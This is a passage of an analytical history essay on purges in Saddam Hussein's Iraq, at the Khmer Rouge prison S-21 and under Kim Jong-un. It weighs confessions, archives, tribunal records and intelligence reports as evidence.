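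There could have been a real conspiracy. Saddam told Piro that his enemies wanted a president who was easier to control. That motive is believable, since members of a ruling coalition have good reason to prefer a sick old man to an ambitious deputy who already runs the country. Assad might well have helped them.

The public evidence of the plot is a confession from a man who had spent a week in custody. When Piro asked 25 years later how the regime had discovered the plot, Saddam refused to answer, saying these were "secrets of the country". Syria denied any involvement. Saddam accused Syrian Baathists of being deeply involved but kept paying Syria the aid promised at a 1978 Arab summit until war with Iran broke out in 1980. He may have kept paying because he did not want to break a promise made in front of other Arab governments.

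Saddam also executed Abdul Khaliq al-Samarrai in 1979, who had once been his main competitor for the leadership of the party's civilian wing. This execution is harder to explain away because al-Samarrai had been in prison since 1973, two years before Mashhadi's supposed group formed.

Saddam also told Piro that the conspirators had plotted "to prevent Saddam from coming to power". Apart from the alleged Syrian help, this could equally describe men who had argued against his succession or men who were preparing a coup. Reuters saw the arrests at the time as a struggle between Saddam and critics of his authoritarian rule. MERIP's *Khalil, Republic of Fear* (1990), a review of the exile Samir al-Khalil's book on the regime, stresses how obsessively the Baathists fabricated enemies.

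Most likely, some of the victims had opposed Saddam's promotion, and he killed them, along with others he distrusted, before they could act against it. This makes the purge mainly preventive, although he did not choose the victims at random. Saddam had learned from the discussion in the RCC who did not want him as president, but that was not evidence that they were plotting.

### Warning and shared guilt

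Saddam told Piro that all party members received the film and that embassies used it to inform Iraqis abroad. Piro reminded him that he had said at the time that nobody who disagreed with the party could "jump on a couple of tanks and overthrow us". Saddam did not remember saying it but agreed that it was what he thought, and said the message was meant for party members as well as for Syria.

A film of a purge is a better warning than a rumour. An officer who hears that plotters have died learns that plotting is dangerous. If he knows that all his colleagues have watched the same film, he also knows that anyone he approaches will remember men shouting their loyalty while guards removed their friends. He will find it harder to recruit a first accomplice, and will probably worry that the man he approaches will report him.

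The purge also made other leaders share responsibility for it. After the five arrests and al-Bakr's departure, the RCC had 16 members, and ten of them had served as investigators or judges. Saddam boasted in a speech on 8 August that this was the first time in the history of revolutionary movements that more than half of a country's supreme leadership had taken part in such a matter. When Piro read this back to him, he answered, "Good, very good." The firing squads would have made lower-ranking members share responsibility too.

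A man who has condemned or shot his colleagues can expect little mercy from their families or from a government that their friends control, so he has a personal reason to keep the ruler in power. In the Killing Game, only the ruler risks execution for having killed his rivals. Shared guilt spreads that risk to his followers. But it protects the ruler less against the accomplices themselves, because if they overthrew him together, they would run the next government and would be unlikely to prosecute one another. Saddam needed fear and surveillance to guard against that.

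### A divided security system

The surveillance system dated from Nazim Kzar's failed coup of 1973. Time's *Iraq* describes how Kzar, the security chief, invited the defence and interior ministers to visit a new "research center" and locked them in its dungeon. According to al-Khalil's book, as reviewed in Marxists Internet Archive's *Iraq*, Saddam then created three police agencies, each answering independently to the party's Regional Command. He kept using Kzar as a lesson, and Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein meeting the Revolutionary Command Council* (1982) summarises a captured recording in which he was still discussing the conspiracy nine years later.

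The captured files are most useful for showing how agencies that had to watch each other also exchanged information. Montgomery and Brill, in *The Captured Baʿthist State Records from the 2003 Iraq War*, distinguish three large collections: files that Kurdish rebels seized in 1991, records that American troops took in 2003 while looking for weapons, and the archive of the Regional Command, which went to the Hoover Institution in California. Joseph Sassoon of Georgetown University used the Hoover collection for his 2012 book on the party and told Stanford News (2018) that he could not have written the book without it. The files document how the party coordinated with the security services and Saddam's office. Middle East Forum reports that Sassoon calls the party, the bureaucracy and the military the three pillars of the state, so the regime relied on more than Saddam and his police.

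The regime also punished whole groups for what some of their members did. In *State of Repression*, Blaydes uses the party's archive to argue that this strengthened the ethnic and religious divisions that the Baathists claimed to have overcome. Collective punishment gives relatives and neighbours a reason to watch one another, but it can also turn innocent people against the regime.

Saddam continued to kill insiders. During the war with Iran he executed his health minister for suggesting that Saddam step down temporarily to end the fighting. Citing the human rights group Middle East Watch, Richards reported in *The Independent* that dozens of prominent Iraqis had later been executed over another alleged plot.

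### The sons-in-law

Hussein Kamil and his brother Saddam Kamil were each married to a daughter of Saddam Hussein. Hussein Kamil had at various times headed the Special Security Organization, the Republican Guard and the weapons industry. On the night of 7 August 1995 the brothers fled to Jordan with their wives, and Hussein Kamil soon announced that he would work to overthrow the regime.

*A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) translates recordings of the meetings that followed. Saddam told the RCC that he had long recognised Kamil's ambition and had therefore refused to make him deputy prime minister. He had warned Kamil that he saw no limit "except the position of Saddam Hussein". Others blamed a recent brain operation or Kamil's theft of state money. Several ministers had known about the theft but not reported it, because Kamil seemed to have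 Saddam's trust. One admitted that some of them were still afraid he would return to power.

This is an example of the dictator's dilemma inside a cabinet. Saddam had several security agencies, yet his ministers did not tell him what they knew about Kamil, who had once run one of them. Saddam said that over the last ten days or so he had noticed something odd in the faces of three people involved, but had not suspected a conspiracy. The ministers' explanations are partly excuses, since by then it was safe to attack Kamil and risky to have been close to him.

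The finance minister, Hikmat al-Azzawi, asked how Saddam could trust any of them now, and said they should all examine their own behaviour and their families'. He also mentioned "the shameless Abd al-Jalil case", which the editors take to mean the Abdul-Jalil executed in 1979. If they are right, Saddam's ministers still referred to the purge 16 years later.

In February 1996 Kamil wrote to Saddam asking for forgiveness. Izzat al-Duri, Saddam's deputy, argued that Kamil would do less harm in Iraq than abroad. Al-Duri wanted Kamil to write a confession saying he was ready to hang in Baghdad's largest square, but also wanted him told that he would be pardoned. Saddam granted the pardon, and Kamil came home. Some analysts found his trust in the pardon so strange that they decided he had been Saddam's agent all along, but the recordings do not support this theory.

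Nobody could make Saddam or his family keep the promise of amnesty. Within days, Saddam's sons Uday and Qusay, his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid and other men attacked the house where Kamil was staying and killed the brothers and much of their extended family in a 13-hour gun battle. Al-Majid, who was also Kamil's uncle, wrote to Saddam that the amnesty did not cancel the family's right to punish a traitor. According to a captured police statement, a man from the Special Security Organization told officers who reached the scene to withdraw because it was a tribal matter.

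Woods and colleagues think it unlikely that the family acted without Saddam's authorisation, but they cite no order from him. The papers they cite include a letter in which the clan asks forgiveness for breaking the law. As in 1979, people close to the victims took part in the killing, and this time Saddam could also say he had pardoned the dead men.

Saddam did not treat every disloyal insider as he treated Kamil. In October 1995 Nizar Hamdun, Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations, sent him a long criticism of the regime and temporarily refused to come home. Saddam accused him of disloyalty in an even longer reply and circulated the criticism for discussion among his own colleagues. Hamdun returned in 1998 and suffered nothing like Kamil's fate. He had complained privately and commanded no troops. Kamil, however, knew about the regime's weapons programmes and Saddam's personal security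 arrangements, and some in Baghdad feared that the Americans wanted him to be Iraq's next ruler.

### What the tapes leave out

In the recordings, Saddam's advisers disagree with one another on important questions, and he occasionally holds votes that are not unanimous. Fear limited what advisers could suggest, as the health minister's death shows, but they did take part in the discussions. The recordings contradict Ahmed Hussein Khudayr al-Samarrai, a former prime minister, who told the FBI that Saddam had made nearly all RCC decisions without debate. After 2003, Saddam's former colleagues had a motive to say that he had decided everything.

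The tapes also show that Saddam understood some of the damage fear was doing. In 1984 he worried that his subordinates were afraid to pass bad news up to their superiors. In 1991 Hussein Kamil told him that his inner circle had been too scared to report the army's low morale. But Saddam could not solve the problem while he was still executing people for unwelcome advice.

However, the speakers almost certainly assumed that Saddam was taping them, so the recordings are not a reliable guide to their private thoughts. The recordings are also incomplete. The regime destroyed some of its most sensitive papers, and no index survives to show which tapes are missing. The number of recordings grew sharply only after January 1981, when Saddam told his staff to tape all telephone calls. The published selection contains no discussion of the 1979 purge from the weeks when he carried it out. Saddam made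 fewer tapes after Kamil's defection. He feared that United Nations weapons inspectors had bugged his palaces and began meeting his advisers outdoors. One of his generals estimated that Saddam went from spending 90 per cent of his time in Baghdad to only 20 per cent.

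## Prison records and a tribunal: the Khmer Rouge and S-21

The Communist Party of Kampuchea, better known as the Khmer Rouge, captured Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and ruled Cambodia until January 1979. As many as two million people may have died under its rule, most of whom had never belonged to the party. But the party also killed thousands of its own officials and soldiers, many of them at S-21, a secret prison in the capital. When the staff fled a Vietnamese invasion, they left behind more than 4,000 confessions and lists of arrivals and executions.

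Thirty years later, the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a tribunal backed by the United Nations, questioned the prison's director about these papers. The director, Kaing Guek Eav, was a former mathematics teacher known as Duch. The court sentenced him in 2010 to 35 years in prison. According to the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *26 July 2010*, appeal judges raised this to life in 2012.

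### The Centre and the zones

The ECCC's *Judgement* (2010) describes a party controlled by a small Standing Committee, whose members included the party secretary, Pol Pot, and his deputy, Nuon Chea. Below this "Party Centre", each zone secretary ran a large region with its own troops and security offices. Zones, ministries and army units reported upwards and were not allowed to communicate with one another, so only the Centre knew what all of them were doing. This rule also made it harder to organise a coup, because zone secretaries had no permitted reason to contact one another.

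In March 1976 a party directive gave the zone leaderships, the General Staff and the central bodies the right to "smash" enemies inside and outside the party. Smashing someone meant arresting him secretly, torturing him for a confession and killing him without telling his family. The zone leaders whom the Centre later killed had therefore been authorised to kill people themselves. According to the ECCC's *Summary of Judgement Case 002/02* (2018), prosecutors later named the zone secretary Ruos Nhim as one of Pol Pot's partners in the regime's crimes. By June 1978 he was a prisoner at S-21.

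### How one arrest led to the next

S-21 opened in October 1975 under a chairman called Nat, and Duch, his deputy, replaced him the following March. The country had at least 196 security centres, but S-21 was the one that dealt with senior officials. The Standing Committee decided which Central Committee members to arrest. For others, Duch said, Nuon Chea usually agreed the arrest with the head of the person's unit, and most units delivered their own people to the prison. The Centre summoned some zone officials to Phnom Penh for a meeting and had them arrested on arrival.

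The interrogators assumed that every prisoner was guilty. Duch divided the interrogators into a "cold" group that used no physical violence, a "hot" group that used it immediately and a "chewing" group that combined both methods over a longer period. He told them to establish prisoners' links to the CIA, the Soviet KGB or Vietnam. Bou Meng, who survived, testified that interrogators beat him and kept asking who had recruited him into the CIA, though he did not know what the CIA was.

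Duch read most of the confessions and sent back any that lacked detail or failed to name other traitors. On one woman's confession, he ordered "moderate torture" to find her network, and told the interrogator to hit her until she stopped saying that she had gone to Vietnam for her grandfather's cancer treatment. Guards and medics had to keep prisoners alive until Duch was satisfied. He then approved their execution and sent his superiors a summary and a list of the people the prisoners had named. His superiors used these lists to choose further arrests. The Phnom Penh Post reports that a prisoner's "string of traitors" sometimes had more than 100 names.

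Forced confessions can keep a purge going by producing new names. Suppose each confession leads on average to 0.8 new arrests. One arrest then leads to 0.8 more, those to 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten. If the average is 1 or more, the arrests continue until the leaders stop following up names or run out of people to arrest. An honest investigation should eventually run out of plotters, but these arrests can continue even if there was no plot, because a tortured prisoner can always name someone he knows.

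The purge also reached S-21's own staff. Prisoners' confessions implicated some of them, and others died for mistakes such as letting a prisoner kill himself before his interrogation. The victims included Nat, the first chairman, and at least 34 interrogators, among them every woman in the unit. Duch admitted that he could not recall his superiors ever sparing a staff member whose arrest he had recommended. An interrogator who doubted the plots therefore had good reason to keep reporting them, as Soviet police officers had in 1937.

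The chain does not account for every prisoner. Prak Khan, a former interrogator, testified that staff never questioned 50 to 60 per cent of them, but the judges found that staff had interrogated the majority. About one confession survives for every three known prisoners. The Centre ordered mass executions in which many people died soon after they arrived, without naming anyone.

### Who the prisoners were

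The 2010 judgment relied on a list of 12,273 prisoners, which prosecutors had compiled from the prison's own records.

| Origin | Prisoners | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The regime's army | 5,609 | 46% |
| Party and government offices | 4,371 | 36% |
| Neither | 1,751 | 14% |
| Not established | 542 | 4% |

About four in five prisoners had therefore served the regime. The list also identifies 876 people, or 7 per cent, as relatives of someone else, including 583 wives. The table's groups include some of these relatives. Only 345 prisoners were Vietnamese.

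Most of the prisoners who had served the regime were not powerful. The 482 from the commerce ministry and its units included people from fisheries, warehouses and a seaport, and another 116 came from the social affairs ministry and its hospitals. Members of the ruling elite therefore made up only a small part of the dead at S-21. The rest were mostly subordinates, many of whom had probably come under suspicion only because of the person they worked for.

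The judges found that S-21 had executed at least 12,272 people. UN News' *Cambodia* reports that the judges believed the true number was considerably larger. Clerks did not register children who arrived with their parents, and the list omits several known prisoners, including Bou Meng. David Chandler, in *Voices from S-21*, puts the number of prisoners at more than 14,000.

In 2016 an investigating judge circulated a new list of 15,101 people, 2,828 more than the previous total, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Memo From Judge Revises S-21 Prisoner Total to Over 15,000*. The ECCC's *HIN Sotheany* describes how an analyst compiled the list from 817 documents, mostly lists of arrivals. Nuon Chea's lawyers objected that S-21 had only registered most of these people before sending them on to labour camps. The analyst had recorded 5,512 execution dates but had not fully reviewed the execution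 lists, so her total is a count of arrivals, not deaths.

The ECCC's *S-21 Prisoner list* explains that the judges at Nuon Chea's trial settled on lower minimums of 10,887 people detained and 11,742 executed. The second number is presumably higher because some people appear only in the execution records.

Nearly everyone who entered S-21 under Duch was killed. He spared about 15 prisoners with useful skills, such as painters and mechanics. Chandler told the court that everybody who entered the prison was killed, whatever they had done, but The Cambodia Daily reports that records survive of releases in the prison's first months, including an order from March 1976, the month Duch took over.

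### The waves of arrests

The prison's lists show how the purge moved from one part of the regime to another. The ECCC's *S-21 Security Centre*, an extract from the indictment of Nuon Chea and others, counts arrests by zone and ministry. An indictment contains only allegations, but these counts come from the lists.

Koy Thuon had led the Northern Zone before he became minister of commerce. In January 1977 the Centre had him arrested at Duch's house. Of the 360 people from his old zone who entered S-21 during the whole period, more than 80 arrived in February. He named some of those arrested in this wave in his confession.

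Hu Nim, the minister of propaganda, was arrested in April 1977. At least 84 people from his ministry were sent to S-21, but their arrests increased only between February and May 1978, about a year after his own. His confession therefore probably did not prompt most of them.

At the end of 1977 the regime broke off relations with Vietnam and made their border war public. It soon came to suspect the Eastern Zone, which bordered Vietnam. The zone's secretary, So Phim, had been a full member of the Standing Committee since 1963. The Centre began purging his zone in January 1978 and later sent troops from elsewhere against it. S-21 took in 1,165 people from the zone over the whole period, nearly 500 of them in June 1978, the month So Phim killed himself. That December the prison's staff took some 300 Eastern Zone prisoners, whom the party accused of rebellion, straight to the execution ground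 at Choeung Ek.

Vorn Vet, another member of the Standing Committee, arrived at S-21 as a prisoner in November 1978. He had been Duch's superior at a wartime prison in the early 1970s. The Centre was still killing its own leaders while Vietnam massed troops on the border. Duch said that in the first days of January 1979 Nuon Chea ordered him to execute everyone left in S-21, and about 200 more people died.

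### A purge that created its own enemy

The party accused the Eastern Zone's officials of working for Vietnam, and the purge gave those who escaped a strong reason to start. An official who expects to be killed whether or not he is loyal gains nothing from loyalty. The officials could have staged a coup, as some purged elites elsewhere have done, but troops from other zones were already moving through the east, and Vietnam was just across the border.

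Heng Samrin, who had commanded a division in the Eastern Zone, fled to Vietnam in 1978. Hun Sen, a younger officer from the same zone and a future prime minister, had fled the year before. With Vietnamese support, the exiles founded a front to overthrow the regime, and Heng Samrin became its leader. Vietnam launched its main attack in late December, captured Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979 and installed him as head of a new government.

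The defectors played only a small part in the fighting. The journalist Nayan Chanda, in an account that the judges cited, describes nine Vietnamese divisions closing in on the capital with three regiments of the front's soldiers. Vietnam and Cambodia had been fighting on the border before the Eastern Zone purge began, so Vietnam might well have invaded without the purge. But the purge had killed or driven away many of the commanders who knew that border best and gave Vietnam experienced Cambodians who could form a government.

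The tribunal never heard Heng Samrin, though it would be useful to know what he thought of his superiors before the purge reached them. According to The Phnom Penh Post's *Chea, Samphan life sentences upheld, though KRT ‘errors’ noted*, appeal judges called the decision not to summon him for Nuon Chea's first trial "unreasonable".

### Why the party killed its own

Ben Kiernan, a historian who interviewed many survivors, sees the purges largely as the result of Pol Pot's campaign to bring the zones under central control and his hostility to anyone he associated with Vietnam. The fate of the zone leaders fits this view. S-21 held at least three zone secretaries, and another, So Phim, killed himself. All of them had commanded troops, which made them dangerous to Pol Pot even if they were loyal.

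Ta Mok, who led the Southwestern Zone and its powerful army, kept his position, and his officials took over posts in the purged zones. The Centre needed one region's forces to destroy the others, so it could not remove every strong commander at once. A struggle between the Centre and the zones also does not explain the killing of Hu Nim, who had a ministry but no army.

Stephen Heder, a political scientist who later worked for the tribunal, objected to Kiernan's sharp division between the Centre and the zones. He argued that officials at every level shared the party's ideas about enemies and that many killed on their own initiative. The directive of March 1976 supports this view, since it let zone leaders decide whom to kill. Heder's argument explains the regime's readiness to kill better than its choice of these particular leaders.

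Pol Pot's circle may also have believed in the plots. The regime was at war with Vietnam, and some people may really have been conspiring against it. The Phnom Penh Post reported that Sem Hoeurn testified about a planned coup and a secret movement called "Khmer White", made up mostly of Northern and Eastern cadres. Nuon Chea's lawyers emphasized such factions because a real plot would make the purge look like self-defence. But Sem Hoeurn said the movement had formed in response to the regime's murders of soldiers and civilians in 1975.

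The secrecy of the confessions is some evidence that the leaders believed them. The regime broadcast Vietnamese prisoners' confessions as propaganda, but it kept those of its own officials secret and meant them for a few senior readers. Leaders who wanted only to kill a rival had little need for hundreds of pages on his contacts. According to Duch, his superiors also asked for photographs of some important prisoners' corpses as proof of death, which suggests that they did not entirely trust even S-21. However, a confession could also help persuade a unit head to give up his subordinates, and the judges found that the confessions served the leaders' political interests by justifying arrests.

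Chandler emphasises the prison itself. He writes that the interrogators' task was to "validate the Party's verdict", and he told the court that Duch worked hard to show the leaders how their suspicions were justified. Duch knew that much of what he sent the leaders was invented, but if they did believe in the plots, his reports could only have strengthened that belief.

These explanations probably apply to different victims. Power and the war with Vietnam best explain why the Centre turned on men like So Phim, while forced confessions help explain how the arrests reached people with no power. The police were mostly following false information, although the purge looked like an informed one. In the Red Army, ties to the alleged plotters had made little difference to an officer's fate, but in Cambodia, arrests from the Northern and Eastern Zones rose sharply around the time their leaders fell.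 This could be because the police were following names in confessions, or because the Centre ordered a clear-out of a whole zone.

### What a forced confession can prove

A confession from S-21 is good evidence of whom the prisoner named, when he named them, and what the interrogators wanted to hear. If someone he named entered the prison soon afterwards, the confession and the record of that person's entry together suggest how the police chose him, but they do not show that either man was a traitor. The ECCC warns users of its prisoner database not to accept information from the confessions as true.

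The tribunal could test the records in ways that historians usually cannot. Prosecutors compared lists and removed 107 apparent duplicates from an earlier total of 12,380. Duch confirmed in court that he had written notes on the documents, including the order "Smash them to pieces" on a list of eight teenagers and nine children. Former guards, interrogators and the head of the records office described the same procedures.

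The trial exposed some of Duch's evasions. He claimed that he had never dealt directly with Sou Met, an army commander who sent prisoners to S-21, and that his own superior, Son Sen, had handed him Sou Met's letters. The judges did not believe him, because some of the letters announced prisoners who would arrive that same evening. They also rejected two accusations against him, finding too little proof that guards had burned foreign prisoners alive or had dropped a child from a three-storey building.

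Duch was a much better witness to how the prison worked than to why people were sent there. He said he generally had not known the specific reasons for an arrest, except for important prisoners. He also had a motive to blame his superiors. Pol Pot died in 1998, before the tribunal existed, and never had to explain in court why he had chosen these victims.

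## Reports from a closed state: Kim Jong-un's purges

The Khmer Rouge left their prison files behind when they fled. North Korea's ruling family is still in power and its files are closed, so outsiders often cannot tell whether an official who disappears is dead. Kim Jong-un took over when his father, Kim Jong-il, died in December 2011, and reports of purges soon followed. A few of these reports are certain, and some have turned out to be false.

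### How outsiders learn of a purge

State media are the best source for the purges they announce, because the regime has little reason to invent a dismissal. They are much less reliable about the reasons, and they also delete old coverage. After Kim purged Jang Song-thaek, his uncle by marriage, the Korean Central News Agency (KCNA) deleted 35,000 articles in Korean and 65,000 in other languages from its website, according to Reporters Without Borders.

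Analysts also track who appears in official photographs and at party meetings. But Michael Madden, an analyst of the North Korean leadership, told The Diplomat (2015) that absence is weak evidence because a missing official may have retired or temporarily lost favour. If that happens much more often than execution, most missing officials have not been executed, just as most people on a list of suspected plotters are innocent when plotters are rare.

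Many reports of executions come from South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS), which uses informants, or from defector-run news outlets, which talk to people inside the country. Madden blamed both kinds of source for false stories. Repetition can make a story look well confirmed. In 2019 a South Korean newspaper reported that Kim Jong-un had sent Kim Yong-chol, a former spy chief who had led talks with the United States, to a labour camp. DW's *North Korea* describes how Reuters picked up the story within minutes, followed by The New York Times and newspapers around the world, all relying on the same report. Kim Yong-chol reappeared in public days later, sitting near the leader, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

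### Officials who reappeared

In 2013 the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo reported that a firing squad had shot Hyon Song-wol, a popular singer, over a sex scandal. She later appeared on North Korean television.

The NIS made a similar mistake about General Ri Yong-gil, the chief of the army's general staff. After he missed two important meetings in February 2016, intelligence officials said Kim had executed him for corruption, according to CBS News' *Former North Korean military chief not dead, South admits*. In May, state media announced that he held several new senior posts. South Korea's Unification Ministry used photographs and video of a party congress to confirm that he was alive, according to VOA. Ri later became defence minister and twice returned as chief of staff.

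These cases do not show how often reports of deaths are wrong, because a false report usually comes to light only if the official returns to public life. If he has instead retired or died of an illness, the mistake might never be discovered. Newspapers also give more attention to a general who reappears after being reported dead than to a report that was correct.

Ri's case suggests that the NIS is better at detecting a removal than at finding out what happened next. He had in fact lost his post as chief of staff that winter. The agency also reported Jang's removal before the regime confirmed it, as DW's *N Korea executes Kim's uncle* (2013) notes.

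### The army chief and the uncle

In July 2012 state media announced that the party had relieved Ri Yong-ho of all his posts because of illness. He had been chief of the general staff since 2009 and sat on the party's highest committee, so he had both military command and political standing. 38 North's *North Korea* (2013) calls him Kim's "primary guardian" during the succession. His removal is certain, but illness is a doubtful reason for removing him from every post at once. Some accounts say he died that month. But 38 North wrote in December 2013 that his punishment had been much milder than Jang's, and there is no good evidence that Kim had him killed.

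The regime itself announced Jang's death. State television showed guards removing him from a party meeting on 8 December 2013. Four days later, a military tribunal of the Ministry of State Security condemned him and he was executed immediately, according to KCNA, as cited in UN News' *DPR Korea*. Details that circulated abroad were less reliable. One story, that Kim had fed him to 120 dogs, came from a satirical post on Chinese social media.

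KCNA published the charges in a statement that was 2,700 words long in English. According to MyJoyOnline's summary, it accused Jang of turning his department into a "little kingdom", taking control of major parts of the economy and stirring up discontent in the army to start a coup. It also accused him of opposing Kim's succession and of standing up reluctantly and clapping half-heartedly when the party promoted Kim. Because everyone in North Korea has to applaud, officials had apparently looked for disloyalty in how enthusiastically he did it.

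Jang was a threat to Kim whether or not he had planned a coup. He had risen to vice-chairman of the National Defence Commission, then the country's top state body, and he could hand out jobs and money through his department. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2013) reported that he also sought foreign investment and oversaw special economic zones near the Chinese border. This work gave him contacts in China, the country North Korea depended on most. KCNA accused him of hoping that his reputation abroad as a reformer would win foreign recognition for a new government.

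The evidence that Jang was plotting a coup is poor. In his published confession he said, "I didn't fix the definite time for the coup," and he supposedly intended to become premier once the economy had collapsed. Dyer, in *North Korea's purge foreshadows future collapse*, thinks it very unlikely that he was planning a coup. Even if the confession were accurate, it would mostly describe an ambitious man waiting for a crisis. Jang did have a faction, which the regime pursued, and it reportedly executed two of his aides before arresting him. So Kim may have been following Jang's connections, as in an informed purge, without discovering any plan to overthrow him.

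Kim Jong-il had also removed an uncle, Kim Yong-ju, whom he saw as a threat to his rise. Kim Yong-ju spent years out of public life but returned in 1993 as a vice-president. Kim Jong-un therefore had a family precedent for ending the threat from an uncle without killing him.

### The defence minister

Hyon Yong-chol, who had replaced Ri Yong-ho as chief of staff and later became defence minister, disappeared in spring 2015. The NIS told South Korean lawmakers that Kim had him executed on 30 April for disloyalty, including falling asleep at a meeting Kim attended. According to *North Korea defense chief said put to death* (2015), the agency said soldiers shot him with anti-aircraft guns while hundreds of officials watched.

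North Korea did not confirm the execution. A member of the South Korean parliament's intelligence committee said that the National Intelligence Service (NIS) had several sources. Crisis Group's *Shadow Boxing on the Korean Peninsula* reports that many analysts questioned the timing of the announcement more than the execution itself. The NIS had reason to want a success, because it had just wrongly predicted that Kim would visit Moscow and a North Korean missile test had apparently surprised the South.

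Hyon lost his ministry and, unlike Ri Yong-gil, has not reappeared, so he was probably executed. The evidence that he was shot with anti-aircraft guns, or that he fell asleep, is weaker. Kim had more obvious reasons to fear a defence minister, who has regular contact with the commanders any coup would need. But there is no independent evidence that Hyon was plotting, or that Kim thought he was.

### The half-brother

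Kim Jong-nam, the eldest son of Kim Jong-il, had lived abroad for years, mostly in Macau. On 13 February 2017 two women smeared a liquid on his face at Kuala Lumpur's international airport, and he died on the way to hospital. Malaysian government chemists identified the liquid as VX, a nerve agent developed for chemical warfare. Security cameras recorded the attack, and investigators confirmed the victim's identity with DNA from one of his children. Because the killing took place outside North Korea, it left more physical evidence than any other linked to Kim Jong-un.

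The evidence that Kim ordered the killing of his half-brother, Kim Jong-nam, is strong but circumstantial. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia on the day of the killing. The two women charged with the murder said that men had hired them for what they thought was a television prank. In 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one woman and accepted a guilty plea to a lesser charge from the other, so no court ruled on who was behind the killing. North Korea denied involvement and suggested that Jong-nam had died of a heart attack. South Korea's intelligence service, the NIS, told lawmakers that Kim had given a standing order to kill Jong-nam and that Jong-nam had written in 2012 to beg for his life, but the agency is the only source for that account.

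Jong-nam held no office and commanded no troops, so he would have had no power in the coalition example. But the regime bases its claim to rule on descent from its founder, Kim Il-sung, and Jong-nam was the founder's grandson. He had also publicly criticised hereditary succession. A foreign government or a group of defectors could have put him forward as an alternative ruler, even if he did not want the job, and kings have killed their brothers for similar reasons.

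Kim did not kill every man with a family claim to power. His full brother Kim Jong-chol apparently remained in Pyongyang, and his father's half-brother Kim Pyong-il served as an ambassador in Europe until 2019. Jong-nam was more exposed than either because he lived outside the regime's control and talked to foreign journalists.

### How many people has Kim executed?

The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean think tank. According to CNN (2016), it estimated in December 2016 that 340 people had been executed on Kim's orders, about 140 of them senior officials in the government, army and party. But UPI (2016) reported the same number as people "dismissed or killed", which would mean it includes people who were purged but not executed.

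The institute is part of the NIS, as HeraldK's *N. Korean leader executes about 100 officials* points out, so its figures are not an independent check on the agency. In July 2015 the NIS had said that Kim had executed more than 90 officials, compared with about ten in his father's first years. JURIST's *South Korea* (2015) noted that nobody knew how the agency had obtained the information.

Other organisations have published totals that look similar. Radio Free Asia's *Kim Jong Un Has Purged a Confirmed 421 Officials* describes a count by the North Korea Strategy Center, a defector-led group. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea has ramped up public executions to instill fear, maximize control* covers a count by the Transitional Justice Working Group, a human rights organisation.

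| Organisation | Total | What it counted | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for National Security Strategy | 340 | People executed, or dismissed or executed | Late 2011 to 2016 | Not published in the news reports |
| North Korea Strategy Center | 421 | Officials purged | From 2010 | Accounts from 25 people |
| Transitional Justice Working Group | At least 358 | People executed | December 2011 to December 2024 | Interviews with 880 defectors, and media reports |

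These numbers cover different periods and different victims, so they cannot be used to confirm one another. The human rights group, which did not limit its count to the elite, found at least 358 deaths in 13 years, while the think tank reported 340 in five. Both could still be right, since defectors cannot report executions they never heard about. It is reasonable to conclude that Kim has had many officials killed, but not to treat 340 as a reliable count.

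High turnover among officials can also make Kim seem to have killed more of them than he has. Bruce Bennett, an analyst at RAND, told CNN that Kim had purged his defence minister five times in five years. One of them, Kim Jong-gak, lost his post in 2012 but returned in 2018 to head the army's political bureau.

### Goldring's account

Goldring's new book, *Purges: How Dictators Fight to Survive*, combines worldwide data with case studies of North Korea, South Korea and Turkey. He argues that dictators purge to consolidate power, to punish disloyalty and to scapegoat officials when the public is a threat.

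All of these motives could apply to Jang. His removal gave Kim control of a large patronage network, and the regime accused him of disloyalty. It also blamed him for the economic chaos after the 2009 currency reform, which cost many North Koreans their savings. The charges alone cannot show which motive mattered most.

Goldring and Ward (2025), in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond*, argue that an ageing dictator builds up a group of officials from outside his inner circle to support his successor. In their account, the successor first relies on this group while he sidelines his predecessor's closest associates, and later purges members of the group itself.

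The early years of Kim's rule broadly fit this pattern. History News Network's *The Dear Leader's Heinous Act* reports that only two of the seven officials who walked beside his father's hearse in December 2011 were still in place two years later. Hyon's fall in 2015 fits the later stage, because he had risen to the top under Kim himself. Ri Yong-ho is harder to classify, because he also walked beside the hearse but Kim Jong-il had promoted him to help secure the succession. If he belonged to the son's support group, Kim turned on one of its most important members within seven months of taking power, before he purged Jang.

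### The army corruption purge of 2026

In June 2026 the party handed Major General Pak Hui-chol to prosecutors. He had been responsible for organisation in the army's General Political Bureau, which enforces loyalty to the party. On 10 July Kim called a joint meeting of party, government and army leaders to denounce him. According to The Korea Times' *NK leader denounces corruption in military at rare meeting* (2026), KCNA said Pak had taken large bribes over four years and created "special illusions about him". He had also allegedly sold promotions and given important posts to his followers.

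Pak's rank understates his power. China Newsweek's *反腐少将”被查，朝鲜领导层重大调整* (2026) explains that the party's Organisation and Guidance Department, which supervises officials throughout the country, traditionally fills his post and uses it to manage party affairs across the army. Kim Jae-ryong, who headed the department, lost his own posts at the June meeting.

Madden writes in *Changes in the KPA High Command* (2026) that Pak did not directly challenge Kim but had created a "shadow hierarchy". Officers who owed their jobs to Pak might have followed him in a crisis, so Kim had a reason to break up the network even if Pak only wanted money. Kim also warned other officers by publicising the case. Yang Moo-jin, a professor quoted in Park's *A purge among North Korean generals* (2026), interpreted the message as telling officers that they were under constant surveillance.

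No public evidence shows that Kim had anyone killed in this purge. The Supreme Court sentenced Pak and some of his followers, but China Newsweek's *少将“花天酒地”，朝鲜宣布对特大腐败分子的判决* (2026) notes that the official statement did not specify the "severe" punishment. Telyashev (2026), in *В КНДР разоблачили и наказали высокопоставленных коррупционеров*, reports that KCNA gave neither the type nor the length of the sentences. Pak is the only general state media named as a defendant, although some headlines referred to a purge of "generals".

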